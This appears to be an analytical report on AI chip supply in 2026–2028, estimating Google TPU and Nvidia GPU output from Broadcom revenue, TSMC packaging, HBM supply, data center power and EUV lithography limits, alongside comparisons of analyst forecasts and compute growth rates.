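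Broadcom forecast AI revenue of $21.7 billion for the quarter to early November, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. This would bring AI revenue for the fiscal year to nearly $58 billion, according to CFi.CN's *谷歌砍博通2027年AI芯片大单 增长前景承压* (2026). If TPU shipments moved in line with AI revenue before the second quarter and after the third, Broadcom shipped about 400,000 TPUs in the first quarter, 485,000 in the second, 800,000 in the third and just over a million in the fourth. The total for 2026 is about 2.7 million TPUs, or 6.4 million H100e.

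Analysts expected more than 2.7 million TPUs. In March 2026, Alicia Xia of GF Securities forecast that Broadcom would make 4.1 million during the year, according to the news site Parameter. The gap may come partly from timing. Analysts often work from TSMC's packaging capacity, and chips are packaged some time before Broadcom ships them. When production is growing fast, many chips packaged late in one year ship in the next. A lower price per chip could also explain the gap. Broadcom's XPU revenue for the fiscal year should be about $42 billion, and 78% of that is $33 billion. Dividing $33 billion by 4.1 million chips gives $8,000, the research firm's price for the v7. Two other sources support a price of $12,000 or more, so 2.7 million is the better estimate, but four million remains possible.

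### Chips made through MediaTek

A count of TPUs based only on Broadcom's revenue misses those that Google obtains through MediaTek. Until 2025 this didn't matter, but Xia's forecast includes 400,000 TPUs from suppliers other than Broadcom in 2026, or 9% of the total, and 2.1 million in 2027, or 27%.

Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) forecasts a similar increase. MediaTek would ship almost five million custom AI chips in 2028, more than ten times as many as in 2026, which implies fewer than 500,000 in 2026. Counterpoint attributes the growth to the TPU 8t and its successor, so MediaTek seems to supply the training chip, although early reports said it would supply the inference chip.

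Google is using MediaTek to save money. Counterpoint Research says Google wants to avoid the 15–20% markup that Broadcom charges for supplying a complete chip. This can't be Broadcom's whole profit, because if Broadcom added only 20% to its costs, a v7 would sell for about $6,000, half the price The Information reported. Counterpoint presumably means a markup on parts, such as memory, that Broadcom buys from others and passes on.

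MediaTek's accounts may not be a good substitute for Broadcom's. In May 2026 the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported that Google was trying to buy wafers directly from TSMC instead of through MediaTek, according to Wallstreetcn's *Will Google's New TPU Orders Flow to Intel?* (2026). If Google succeeds, MediaTek's revenue per TPU will no longer include the wafers, and dividing that revenue by the price of a complete chip would undercount TPUs.

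### Chips Google doesn't keep

In 2024 and 2025 Google bought nearly every TPU that Broadcom made. We now have to distinguish between the number of TPUs that suppliers make, the number that Google receives, and the number that Google still owns after selling some to others.

Anthropic is the largest outside buyer. In December 2025, Tan named it as the customer that had ordered $10 billion worth of TPUs, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had committed to more than a million TPUs, buying about 400,000 directly and renting about 600,000 through Google Cloud. Google owns the rented chips, so they count toward its capex and installed stock, and only the 400,000 Anthropic is buying directly should be subtracted from Google's total.

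If the $10 billion order was for those 400,000 chips, Anthropic paid $25,000 per TPU, about twice what Google pays. The most likely reason is that Anthropic bought complete systems, while Google buys modules and builds its own servers. If Anthropic's systems count as XPU revenue, the revenue method counts each of its TPUs about twice, because it divides that revenue by $12,000. At these prices, the $12.2 billion in the third fiscal quarter would have covered 600,000 TPUs for Google and 200,000 for Anthropic, leaving no revenue from Broadcom's other customers. Anthropic therefore probably received fewer than 200,000 TPUs that quarter or paid less than $25,000 each.

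The one gigawatt that Broadcom planned to deliver to Anthropic in 2026 would be about 600,000 chips, not 400,000, at Epoch AI's conversion of about 1,700 watts of data center capacity per chip. Anthropic may have ordered more since November 2025, or each chip may need about 2,500 watts. A range of 400,000 to 600,000 covers both possibilities. Subtracting Anthropic's chips from the 2.7 million TPUs from Broadcom and up to 400,000 from MediaTek leaves roughly 2.6 million for Google in 2026.

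Google sells some of these TPUs to other companies. It first included those sales in its cloud revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) names Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as TPU customers.

No one has published how many TPUs Google has sold in this way. Alphabet's inventory grew by $10.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the whole increase were TPUs, it would be about 550,000 chips waiting for buyers, at the installed cost of $20,000 per TPU assumed earlier for Google. The true number is probably lower because inventory also includes other goods. As a rough estimate, Google keeps between 2 and 2.5 million of the TPUs it receives in 2026.

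| Year | Spending on TPUs through Broadcom, billions of dollars | TPUs made, millions | TPUs Google receives, millions | H100e made, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7–7.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.55 |
| 2025 | 12–13 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 2026, partly forecast | 33 | 3.1 (2.5–4) | 2.6 (2–3.5) | 7.5 (6–10) |

The first two rows follow Broadcom's fiscal years. The 2026 spending figure includes what Anthropic pays Broadcom. The 2026 H100e figure includes an assumed 400,000 TPU 8t chips at 3.2 H100e each, which would be 13% of that year's chips and 17% of its computing power.

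Epoch AI values a TPU at what Google pays its suppliers and an Nvidia GPU at what the customer pays Nvidia. It notes that this comparison is fair as long as Google is the only direct customer for TPUs. Once Anthropic buys them at $25,000 each, Google and Anthropic pay different prices for a TPU.

### Who will take the next chips?

Sales to outsiders will grow quickly if Broadcom keeps to its plans. Tan said in June that Anthropic would get access to another five gigawatts of TPU computing beginning in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Futurum's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* gives five gigawatts for 2027 and another ten for 2028. At 1,700 watts per TPU, those would be 2.9 million and 5.9 million TPUs. Newer chips may use more power, which would lower these counts.

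These plans are hard to reconcile with Broadcom's revenue forecast. Its finance chief, Amie Thuener, projected that AI revenue would double in 2027 and again in 2028, according to The Stack's *Broadcom's revenue booms, but AI labs need help buying custom chips*, which would bring it to about $116 billion and then $232 billion. If XPUs remain 73% of the total, they will bring in $85 billion in fiscal 2027. At $25,000 per chip, the five gigawatts for Anthropic would cost $74 billion, leaving $11 billion in XPU revenue from all other customers. Yet Futurum reports that Broadcom expects tens of billions of dollars a year from Google alone. Anthropic will therefore probably receive part of the five gigawatts after fiscal 2027, or pay considerably less per chip.

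Customers may also be unable to use the chips as fast as Broadcom can supply them. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Tan said Broadcom could "ship significantly more" but wondered whether customers would deploy the chips. The forecast accounts for the availability of data center sites as well as limits on supply, and some analysts on the call thought it conservative.

Google's share of XPU revenue will also become harder to estimate as Broadcom adds customers. OpenAI has a contract for 1.3 gigawatts of its own custom chips in 2027. Meta plans to deploy three gigawatts through 2028, with the first starting to arrive in the second half of 2027. Two other customers have placed orders worth $6 billion. If XPU revenue is $85 billion, an error of ten percentage points in the TPU share would change the estimate of TPU revenue by $8.5 billion, or about 700,000 chips at $12,000 each. In fiscal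 2025, the same error would have changed it by only $1.3 billion.

### How analysts' forecasts rose

Analysts have raised their TPU forecasts repeatedly since summer 2025, partly because they expect Google and Broadcom to sell more TPUs to other companies. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* (2025) says the firm told clients in August 2025 about "massive upward revisions" to 2026 orders, which it attributed to Google's plan to sell systems to outside customers. Xia gave outside sales as the main reason for raising the 2027 forecast from 6 million to 7.9 million. A higher forecast of TPU production therefore doesn't mean Google itself will have that much more computing power.

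An expert quoted in Third Bridge's *Wrapping up 2025* gave one of the lowest forecasts of how many TPUs Google would deploy. The next figures came from the research firm TrendForce, which relayed a report by Taiwan's *Commercial Times* based on supply chain sources. Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* gives the same numbers for 2027 and 2028, so the two may share a source. Later forecasts came from FundaAI, a research firm cited in Wccftech's *Google Taps MediaTek to Build TPUv9 “Triggerfish”*, and from Fubon, as reported by Tom's Hardware. Duprey's *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (2026) reported another in August. The highest appears in Rallies' *DRAM Demand to Surge 27%, TPU Shipments May Exceed 35M Units*, which doesn't name the analysts.

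| Forecast, millions of TPUs | Date | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert quoted by Third Bridge | end of 2025 | 2–3 | 3–4 | |
| *Commercial Times*, through TrendForce | about the end of 2025 | | 5 | 7 |
| Peddie | undated | 4, up from 2 | 5 | 7 |
| GF Securities, through Parameter | March 2026 | 4.5 | 7.9, up from 6 | |
| FundaAI, through Wccftech | June 2026 | | 10–11 | |
| Fubon, through Tom's Hardware | July 2026 | | | 12–15 |
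| Duprey | August 2026 | | 8.8 | |
| Analysts cited by Rallies | undated | 4.3 | | over 35 |

Forecasts for 2027 differ by a factor of more than three. As a rough check, if TPUs bring in 78% of the $85 billion Broadcom projects, that $66 billion would buy 5.5 million chips at $12,000 each or 4.4 million at $15,000. Adding Xia's 2.1 million from other suppliers gives 6.5–7.6 million. The forecasts of 7.9 and 8.8 million are a little above this range, and could be right if Broadcom's outlook is as conservative as some analysts think. Ten or eleven million would require much cheaper chips or far more from MediaTek. The forecast of 3–4 million now looks too low for all TPUs, but could still be close for the chips Google itself deploys.

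Thirty-five million TPUs is not a credible annual total for 2028. At $12,000 each, they would cost $420 billion, while Broadcom's projection implies XPU revenue of about $170 billion that year. Even if MediaTek supplied five million of them, selling the rest would bring Broadcom more than twice its projected XPU revenue. The figure might be a cumulative total for several years, since 4.5 million for 2026, 10 or 11 million for 2027 and 12–15 million for 2028 add up to 27–31 million.

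Fubon's forecast of 12–15 million is more plausible. With five million from MediaTek, Broadcom would have to supply 7–10 million, which would cost $84–120 billion at $12,000 each. But Fubon expects the ninth-generation TPU to have four compute dies, up from two in the v7. If that doubled the price, the total would be $168–240 billion, which would equal or exceed Broadcom's projected revenue from all XPUs, including those for OpenAI and Meta. The lower end of Fubon's range is therefore more likely. Fubon forecasts 12.4 million Nvidia GPUs in 2028, so its TPU forecast would put Google about level with Nvidia or ahead of it. Google might need Intel's factories as well as TSMC's to obtain that many TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware.

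### The reported cut for 2027

Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities, reported on November 20 that Google had cut its 2027 orders of the Broadcom-designed TPU 8i by about a million. He based this on an industry survey, not on an announcement by Google or Broadcom. Seyfferth wrote that the report sent Broadcom's shares down by 11%. The earliest news item, Eastmoney's *郭明錤：谷歌已削减了2027年博通设计的TPU 8i系列出货量约100万台* (2026), says that most of the chips cut were the 8i Max, a more expensive version. The cut was about 20% of the TPU 8i shipments planned for the year, which implies that Google had planned about five million and now plans about four million.

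According to Eastmoney's *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重* (2026), Kuo also reported that Google expects to take more TPU 8t chips from MediaTek in 2027, although the details are not settled. Headlines about the cut left this out. CFi.CN attributes the change to a shortage of chips and data center power, which has led Google to concentrate on developing its most advanced models. Google would therefore be moving from inference chips to training chips, and its total might not fall.

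A million TPU 8i chips provide about 2.6 million H100e. The 8t is faster, so about 800,000 of them would provide the same computing power. More would be needed if the 8i Max is faster than the ordinary 8i. Losing sales of a million chips at $12,000 or more each would cost Broadcom at least $12 billion, or 14% of the XPU revenue implied by its projection for 2027.

Thuener made that projection before Kuo's report. Broadcom publishes its next results on December 9. A lower forecast for 2027 would support Kuo's account of the cut, but it wouldn't cover the additional chips from MediaTek, so it wouldn't show that Google is obtaining fewer TPUs.

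## Do factories, memory and electric power fit the chip counts?

Factory capacity, memory supply and electric power provide a way to check chip counts without using chip prices. For 2026, all three are consistent with about seven million Nvidia GPUs and three million TPUs. They are also consistent with some of the higher analyst estimates, so they are more useful for setting upper limits than for producing precise counts. They also limit future growth, but for different lengths of time, because a packaging line takes months to expand and a chip factory takes years.

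### Packaging capacity

In the CoWoS process, TSMC mounts processor dies and memory stacks on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them. It makes many interposers on one round wafer, 300 millimeters across, so analysts state packaging capacity in wafers per month. The number of accelerators a customer can get is:

accelerators per year = wafers per month × 12 × customer's share × packages per wafer × yield

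Yield, the fraction of packages that work, is above 98% for CoWoS, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026).

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity. Epoch AI uses analysts' reports to estimate it at 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 90,000–110,000 at the end of 2026. Other figures for 2026 are higher. In March, Zeng's *Foundry 2.0* (2026) gave a target of 125,000, and in September, AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gave 130,000.

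These are year-end figures, so multiplying them by 12 overstates the year's total. If capacity rose steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month, TSMC could package 1.2 million wafers in 2026, not 1.56 million. Packaging happens about eight weeks before a chip is sold, so the GPUs Nvidia sells in its fiscal 2027 were mostly packaged between December 2025 and November 2026, when TSMC could package about 1.14 million wafers.

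Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 58.5% of TSMC's capacity in 2025. Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to need 60% of all CoWoS wafers in 2026, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). A 60% share of 1.14 million wafers is 684,000.

The number of packages per wafer is less certain. GMT8 Press reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that 510,000 wafers will yield 5.4 million Nvidia chips, or 10.6 per wafer. At that rate, 684,000 wafers would yield 7.3 million GPUs, close to the seven million estimated from Nvidia's revenue.

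A wafer has room for more GPUs than this. The B200's interposer can be as large as 2,831 square millimeters, according to 3DTested's *TSMC mulls massive 1,000W-class multi-chiplet processors*. A square of that size is 53 millimeters on a side, and 17 of them fit on a wafer if the outer three millimeters are unusable. With a yield of 98%, the same 684,000 wafers would give 11.4 million GPUs. The real number per wafer is probably in between. Rubins may need larger packages than Blackwells. Morgan Stanley expected 44% of the chips to be Rubins, but they will make up only about a tenth of Nvidia's GPUs in fiscal 2027.

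The packaging check therefore shows that seven million GPUs are possible, but it doesn't rule out Fubon's 8.2 million, which a more recent forecast supports. Nvidia could need 1.2 million wafers in 2027, 57% more than in 2026, according to Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027*. That implies 764,000 wafers in 2026, or 8.1 million GPUs at 10.6 per wafer. Timing may explain part of the gap between the two estimates. Counting chips by the calendar year in which TSMC packages them, instead of the fiscal year in which Nvidia sells them, adds about 400,000, a third of the gap.

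The same check supports the lower counts for TPUs. In the forecast relayed by GMT8 Press, Broadcom had reserved 145,000 wafers for 2026, to cover TPUs as well as chips for Meta and OpenAI. The forecast appears to be old, since its Nvidia figure matches one from July 2025. Estimates of Nvidia's needs have since risen by 28%, and a similar rise would give Broadcom 186,000 wafers. A TPU v7 has two compute dies and 192 gigabytes of memory, like a B200, so its package is probably about the same size. Broadcom could then get 2 to 3.1 million chips from those wafers, at 10.6 to 16.7 working packages per wafer. That range includes the 2.7 million TPUs estimated from its revenue. The 4.1 million TPUs that GF Securities forecast would take at least 245,000 wafers, a fifth of TSMC's capacity for the year, though Broadcom has also reserved some capacity at the packaging company ASE.

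### Why larger packages mean fewer chips

Packaging capacity is growing quickly. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, and AsiaAI.FYI gives 260,000 by 2028. If those are year-end figures, TSMC could package about 65% more wafers in 2027 than in 2026, and 39% more in 2028 than in 2027.

The number of accelerators will grow more slowly, because each one is taking up more of a wafer. A lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon with light, can expose only about 830 square millimeters at a time. Designers get around this by putting several dies in one package. Blackwell has two, and Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra has four. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC plans to offer interposers (the layers that connect dies within a package) 14 times the size of a single exposure, with room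 for 24 memory stacks, before the end of the decade.

A square interposer of that size would be about 108 millimeters on a side. It would have four times the area of the B200's interposer, but the number that fit on a wafer would fall nearly sixfold, from 17 to three, because larger rectangles waste more of the round wafer's edge.

### High-bandwidth memory

The calculation for memory is similar:

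accelerators per year = gigabytes of HBM supplied × customer's share × packaging yield ÷ gigabytes per chip

Packaging yield matters here because the memory in a failed package is usually lost too. Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars instead of gigabytes because memory makers disclose more about their revenue than about their output. It estimates the HBM market at $35 billion in 2025 and Nvidia's share at 69%.

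According to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), 27.69 billion gigabits would be nearly 80% of HBM demand in 2026. Total demand would then be about 35 billion gigabits, or 4.3 billion gigabytes. If Nvidia takes 69% of that, it has enough for about ten million B300s, which have 288 gigabytes each.

That is three million more GPUs than its revenue suggests. One reason is that Nvidia buys memory well before it sells the finished chips, and its inventory is growing. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 include memory in that inventory and about 700,000 finished but unsold H200s. Nvidia's share of memory in gigabytes is also probably below its 69% share of memory spending, because it buys the newest and most expensive memory.

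Counting memory from the chips avoids the second problem. Six million Blackwells, four-fifths of them B300s, contain 1.6 billion gigabytes. Adding 750,000 Rubins and 3.1 million TPUs brings the total to 2.4 billion, or 57% of the year's demand. The other 43% has to cover AMD, Amazon, smaller designers, failed packages and chips for early 2027. Memory supply is therefore large enough for these counts, and it would still be large enough if the counts were 8.2 million GPUs and four million TPUs.

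Even so, memory is not plentiful. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used 97% of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2025, up from about two-thirds in 2024. Memory makers can produce more HBM by making less ordinary memory, but HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit, and Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with the newest type.

They calculate, for example, that a 25% fall in sales of phones, PCs and other consumer devices would free the 27,690 million gigabits mentioned above, which are ordinary memory. The same wafers could produce only a third as many bits of HBM, which would raise HBM supply by about 27%, not 80%. Chiam and colleagues expect consumer sales to fall by only 10–15%, enough for 11–16% more HBM.

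### Processor wafers

The supply of processor wafers barely limited AI chip production in 2025, when the four designers used about 10% of TSMC's most advanced capacity. They could get more wafers by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. This became harder in 2026 because Nvidia, Google and Amazon are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometer process at the same time. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take just under 60% of that process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, which would leave few wafers to outbid other customers for.

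They also estimate how many accelerators could be made from 3-nanometer wafers that phone makers gave up. About 109,000 wafers would make 0.7 million Rubins or 1.5 million TPU v7s, so each wafer would make roughly 6.4 Rubins or 13.7 TPUs.

These ratios let us test Fubon's forecasts for 2028. If the 12.4 million GPUs were all Rubins, they would need 1.9 million wafers. Twelve million TPUs, the low end of Fubon's range, would need another 0.9 million even if they were no larger than the v7. That totals 2.8 million wafers, but Zeng's target for TSMC, 165,000 wafers a month, comes to only two million a year. Both forecasts can be right only if TSMC expands well beyond that target or many of the chips are made elsewhere, such as on TSMC's 2-nanometer process or in Intel's factories.

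Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that 3-nanometer wafers had become the main limit and that packaging was getting easier to obtain. But in July TSMC's chief executive called packaging capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). By September TSMC was short of 3-nanometer, 2-nanometer and packaging capacity (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

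### Counting chips from data centers

A data center large enough for hundreds of thousands of accelerators is hard to hide. Satellite images show when the buildings and cooling equipment go up, and generator permits often state the generators' maximum output. Dylan Patel says SemiAnalysis estimates data center capacity from land purchases, permits and turbine orders. Dividing a site's power by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips the site can power.

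A data center needs much more power per chip than the chip itself uses. A rack of 72 GB200s draws 132 kilowatts, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the researcher Romeo Dean. That is 1,830 watts per GPU, or about 545,000 GPUs per gigawatt. Dylan Patel estimates that cooling and electrical losses add 20–30%, which reduces the number to 420,000–455,000. Storage and networking equipment outside the racks also needs power, so 400,000 GB200s per gigawatt is a reasonable round figure.

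| Chip | Watts per chip, everything included | Chips per gigawatt | H100e per gigawatt, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 2,500 | 400,000 | 1.0 |
| TPU v7 | 1,700 | 590,000 | 1.4 |
| Rubin | 2,800 | 350,000 | 3.1 |

The Rubin row is based on Nvidia's statement that OpenAI's planned 4.25-gigawatt site could hold 1.5 million GPUs, or about 353,000 per gigawatt. Dylan Patel says that a gigawatt of Rubins takes about 55,000 3-nanometer wafers, which at 6.4 GPUs per wafer would yield nearly the same number, 352,000. The match is partly luck, since some of those wafers go into processors and switches rather than GPUs.

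At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world had more than 15 million H100e of AI chips, drawing over 10 gigawatts. At the GB200 figure of one million H100e per gigawatt, which includes servers, cooling and losses, those chips would need at least 15 gigawatts. Epoch's power figure is lower because it can cover little more than the chips themselves. It works out to 667 watts per H100e, slightly less than the 700 watts at which Nvidia rates a bare H100. The actual total was probably above 15 gigawatts, because many of the chips were H100s and other models that need more power per H100e than a GB200.

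The conversion can also show whether data centers will have enough power for the chips made in 2026. Six million Blackwells, 750,000 Rubins and 3.1 million TPUs need about 22 gigawatts. In March, Dylan Patel expected the United States to add roughly 20 gigawatts during the year, measured at the servers, or 24–26 with cooling and losses. More than 70% of AI data centers are in the United States, so the world might add up to 34–37 gigawatts. That would be enough for these chips and leave some for other accelerators and ordinary servers. But some data centers have fallen behind schedule since Patel made his estimate.

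### Amazon's two campuses

A chip count based on data centers is most reliable for the sites it covers and less reliable when extended to a whole company, as Epoch AI's overestimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips shows.

You et al. began with two campuses that Amazon had built for Anthropic, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and near Canton, Mississippi. From satellite images and Amazon's statements, they estimated that the two sites had 750,000 Trainium2 chips in June 2025 and about 1.3 million by January 2026. New Carlisle had a million of these, a number Amazon had also given.

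You and colleagues then estimated how many chips were elsewhere. Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2 grew by 150% in the quarter after the sites began operating, which suggested that the two campuses held over half of the chips that Amazon rented out. Amazon also used some chips for its own services, so they estimated that the campuses held about half of the total. This gave a total of 2.5 million chips, with a range of two to three million.

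If the two campuses held 1.3 million of the 1.4 million chips that Amazon later disclosed, their share was 93%. Epoch AI has also estimated that they held about a million, which would make their share a little over 70%. With either estimate, the count for the campuses was much more accurate than the assumption about the rest of the chips.

Morgan Stanley did better with a packaging estimate. In early 2025 it used TSMC's wafer allocations to forecast that Amazon would get 1.1–1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. You et al. thought this was too low, because the two campuses alone seemed to hold nearly that many. But Amazon's total of 1.4 million also includes chips from 2024, so the forecast was about right or slightly too high. It might have prompted You et al. to consider whether the two campuses held a larger share of Amazon's chips.

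### From delivery to use

Chip counts based on sales should not exactly match counts based on data centers, because chips take time to install. Dylan Patel says some cloud companies need six months to get GPUs running. About 15% of Blackwells have to be removed after installation. Some only need to be plugged back in, while others go back to Nvidia or its partners for repair or replacement.

When shipments are growing quickly, even a short delay in installation leaves many chips idle. If the total number of chips ever shipped doubles each year, a six-month delay means 29% of them are not yet in use, and a three-month delay means 16%. These shares stay the same while growth is steady, so the delay lowers the amount of computing power in use but not its growth rate. But if the delay lengthens, capacity in use will grow more slowly than shipments.

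According to CRN, Broadcom's Hock Tan was confident in September 2026 that the company would ship $350 billion of AI chips and networking products over two years, but he said customers wouldn't necessarily have all 30 gigawatts of planned capacity running by then. Broadcom doesn't supply the memory for the systems its chips go into, so he was concerned that a memory shortage could delay them. He was also concerned that data center construction could run late.

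Tan also had a reason to be cautious, since a modest forecast is easier to meet. But Microsoft has cut its 2026 spending because its data centers are late, which makes the concern more credible. Broadcom's sales in 2027 and 2028 may therefore overstate how much computing power its customers can use.

### Lithography as a ceiling

Dylan Patel argues that by 2028 or 2029 the main limit on AI chips will be the machines that print their finest features. These machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them. His calculation starts with what a gigawatt of Rubins requires:

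- The 55,000 3-nanometer wafers each go through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes.
- Another 6,000 5-nanometer wafers and 170,000 memory wafers bring the total to about two million passes.
- One machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it can do about 590,000 passes a year.

Making a gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes about 3.5 machines. Chipmakers already have 250–300. ASML can make about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and Dylan Patel expects it to make slightly more than 100 a year by 2030. Chipmakers would then have about 700 machines, enough to make 200 gigawatts of chips a year.

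Dylan Patel put capacity additions in 2026 at 20–30 gigawatts, so reaching this ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year by 2030 would take annual growth of 61–78%. If all the capacity added at that rate powered Rubins, it would support about 620 million H100e a year, roughly 20 times what Nvidia and the makers of TPUs will supply in 2026.

The practical limit is lower because phones, PCs and ordinary servers also need EUV machines. If AI got half of them, it could add 100 gigawatts in 2030, or growth of 35–50% a year. However, Dylan Patel deliberately left out improvements in the machines, which have more than doubled in capability since the first models. Chipmakers could also run each chip at higher power, which gets more computing out of the same wafer but makes cooling harder.

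### Could money raise the ceiling?

In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Dwarkesh Patel and Dean stress that chip factories are cheap compared with the revenue from the chips. TSMC spent $150 billion on capex over five years, and Nvidia used about a fifth of its capacity. Nvidia's share of that spending was about $6 billion a year, and it supported roughly $200 billion of Nvidia revenue in 2025. Patel and Dean call this a "fab capex overhang" and point out that Nvidia could pay for entire new generations of factories.

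The same argument applies to power. The three largest gas turbine makers expect to sell about $100 billion of turbines over five years, enough for around 100 gigawatts. If data center builders paid twice as much, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of the turbine makers' capex. Power generation is only about 7% of a data center's cost, so the builders could afford the higher price.

Dylan Patel agrees that the money is available. The EUV machines needed for a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data center costs about $50 billion. The disagreement is over how quickly suppliers can use the money to increase production. Chen says packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months, and the other times below come from Patel and the Dwarkesh Podcast essay.

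| What has to be built | Lead time | Ready if ordered in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging equipment | 7–9 months or more | third quarter of 2027 |
| Large data center | 8 months to 2 years | August 2027 to end of 2028 |
| Factory for processors or memory | 2–3 years | end of 2028 to end of 2029 |
| Grid connection for a large power source | over 5 years | 2032 or later |

Spending has already expanded packaging capacity. TSMC is on course to finish 2026 with capacity for perhaps 130,000 wafers a month, above the range Epoch AI had used for that date.

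For processors and memory, however, lead times matter more than the overhang through 2028. TSMC's capex passed its previous peak only in 2025, and Chiam and colleagues expect a shortage of cleanroom space, the dust-free halls where chips are made, to keep it from meeting demand for two years. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built few new factories, so Dylan Patel expects no meaningful new ones before late 2027 or 2028. Dwarkesh Patel and Dean predicted that buyers would offer to pay for expansion, and customers have reportedly offered to finance new production lines and EUV machines for SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI still expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

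There is time to build more factories by 2030, but ASML may not be able to make enough machines to equip them. Its suppliers make parts such as mirrors in small numbers with highly specialized workers, and Dylan Patel doubts they can expand quickly. He also says they haven't really tried, because they don't expect demand to be so high. His figure of about 100 machines a year is therefore partly a forecast of what ASML will choose to do.

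Even a successful effort to raise ASML's output would take time to matter, because most of the machines in use in 2030 will be older. If large orders now raised output by 50% in both 2029 and 2030, chipmakers would have about 100 more machines, or 14% more than in Dylan Patel's estimate, and the ceiling would rise from 200 gigawatts to about 230.

### Electric power

Power is easier to expand, although it is already causing delays. Lin (2026) reports in *Google scales TPU systems to 1 million chips* that Google described power constraints as a problem in linking up to a million TPUs. Grid connections are slow, but data center builders can avoid them by generating electricity on site. Dylan Patel expects about half of new capacity to use on-site power by the end of the decade. Besides large turbines, builders can use ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. These cost more,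 but doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 only from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour.

Workers may be harder to find than generators. About 5,000 people worked on building a 1.2-gigawatt data center in Abilene, Texas. At that rate, 100 gigawatts would take about 417,000 workers. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and eight million construction workers. Dwarkesh Patel and Dean think labor might become the most severe shortage. Dylan Patel also calls it a very large constraint, but he expects builders to ease it by assembling more of each data center in factories, many of them in Asia.

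## How fast is the world's AI computing capacity growing?

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 3.3 times a year from 2022 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI published this rate in January 2026, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October, it reported in *Data Insights* that the computing power sold had grown more slowly since 2024, by about 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2026 will probably add up to about 54 million H100 equivalents, up from 20 million a year earlier.

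The choice between the two rates matters a lot over several years. In three years, capacity grows 36-fold at 3.3 times a year and 16-fold at 2.5 times a year.

Most of the difference comes from 2023, when companies rushed to buy the new H100 after ChatGPT's success. The table compares the last quarter of each year for Nvidia and Google, the two makers with the longest records. The figures through 2024 come from Epoch AI's sales table, and those for 2025 from Voronoi's *Ranked*.

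| Last quarter of | H100e sold by Nvidia and Google, millions | Growth over a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.09 | |
| 2023 | 0.53 | 5.9 times |
| 2024 | 1.52 | 2.9 times |
| 2025 | 3.94 | 2.6 times |

The growth factor of 3.3 may also be slightly too high because Epoch AI's data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei start only in 2024, so their addition looks like growth. Epoch AI thinks the effect is minimal, since it puts these makers at less than 10% of production at that time. But in its table from late January 2026, they account for about a quarter of the H100e sold in the first quarter of 2024, although Epoch AI later lowered its estimate for Amazon. Leaving the three makers out of that table lowers the fitted yearly growth factor by about 9%, which would reduce 3.3 to 3.0.

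Epoch AI found some evidence that growth slowed further in 2026, but it was not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had no revenue from Rubin until after July.

### Why an earlier estimate was 2.3

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019, with a 90% interval of 2.2 to 2.5. It started from a database of known AI data centers, which covered about 20% of Nvidia's sales, and assumed that the other 80% had the same mix of GPUs. It then subtracted chips that had probably failed.

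Most importantly, this trend measures growth in the total stock, while the 3.3 figure measures growth in new sales. Epoch AI presents both as growth in total capacity. The two rates are the same when sales grow steadily for many years, but sales jumped in 2023 and 2024. In the earlier analysis, the total capacity of Nvidia chips grew by a factor of 2.7 in 2024, although more than four times as much was added that year as in 2023.

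The earlier series also starts three years before the later one and ends in 2024, when Blackwell had barely begun to ship. It therefore reflects the 2023 surge less and the switch to Blackwell hardly at all.

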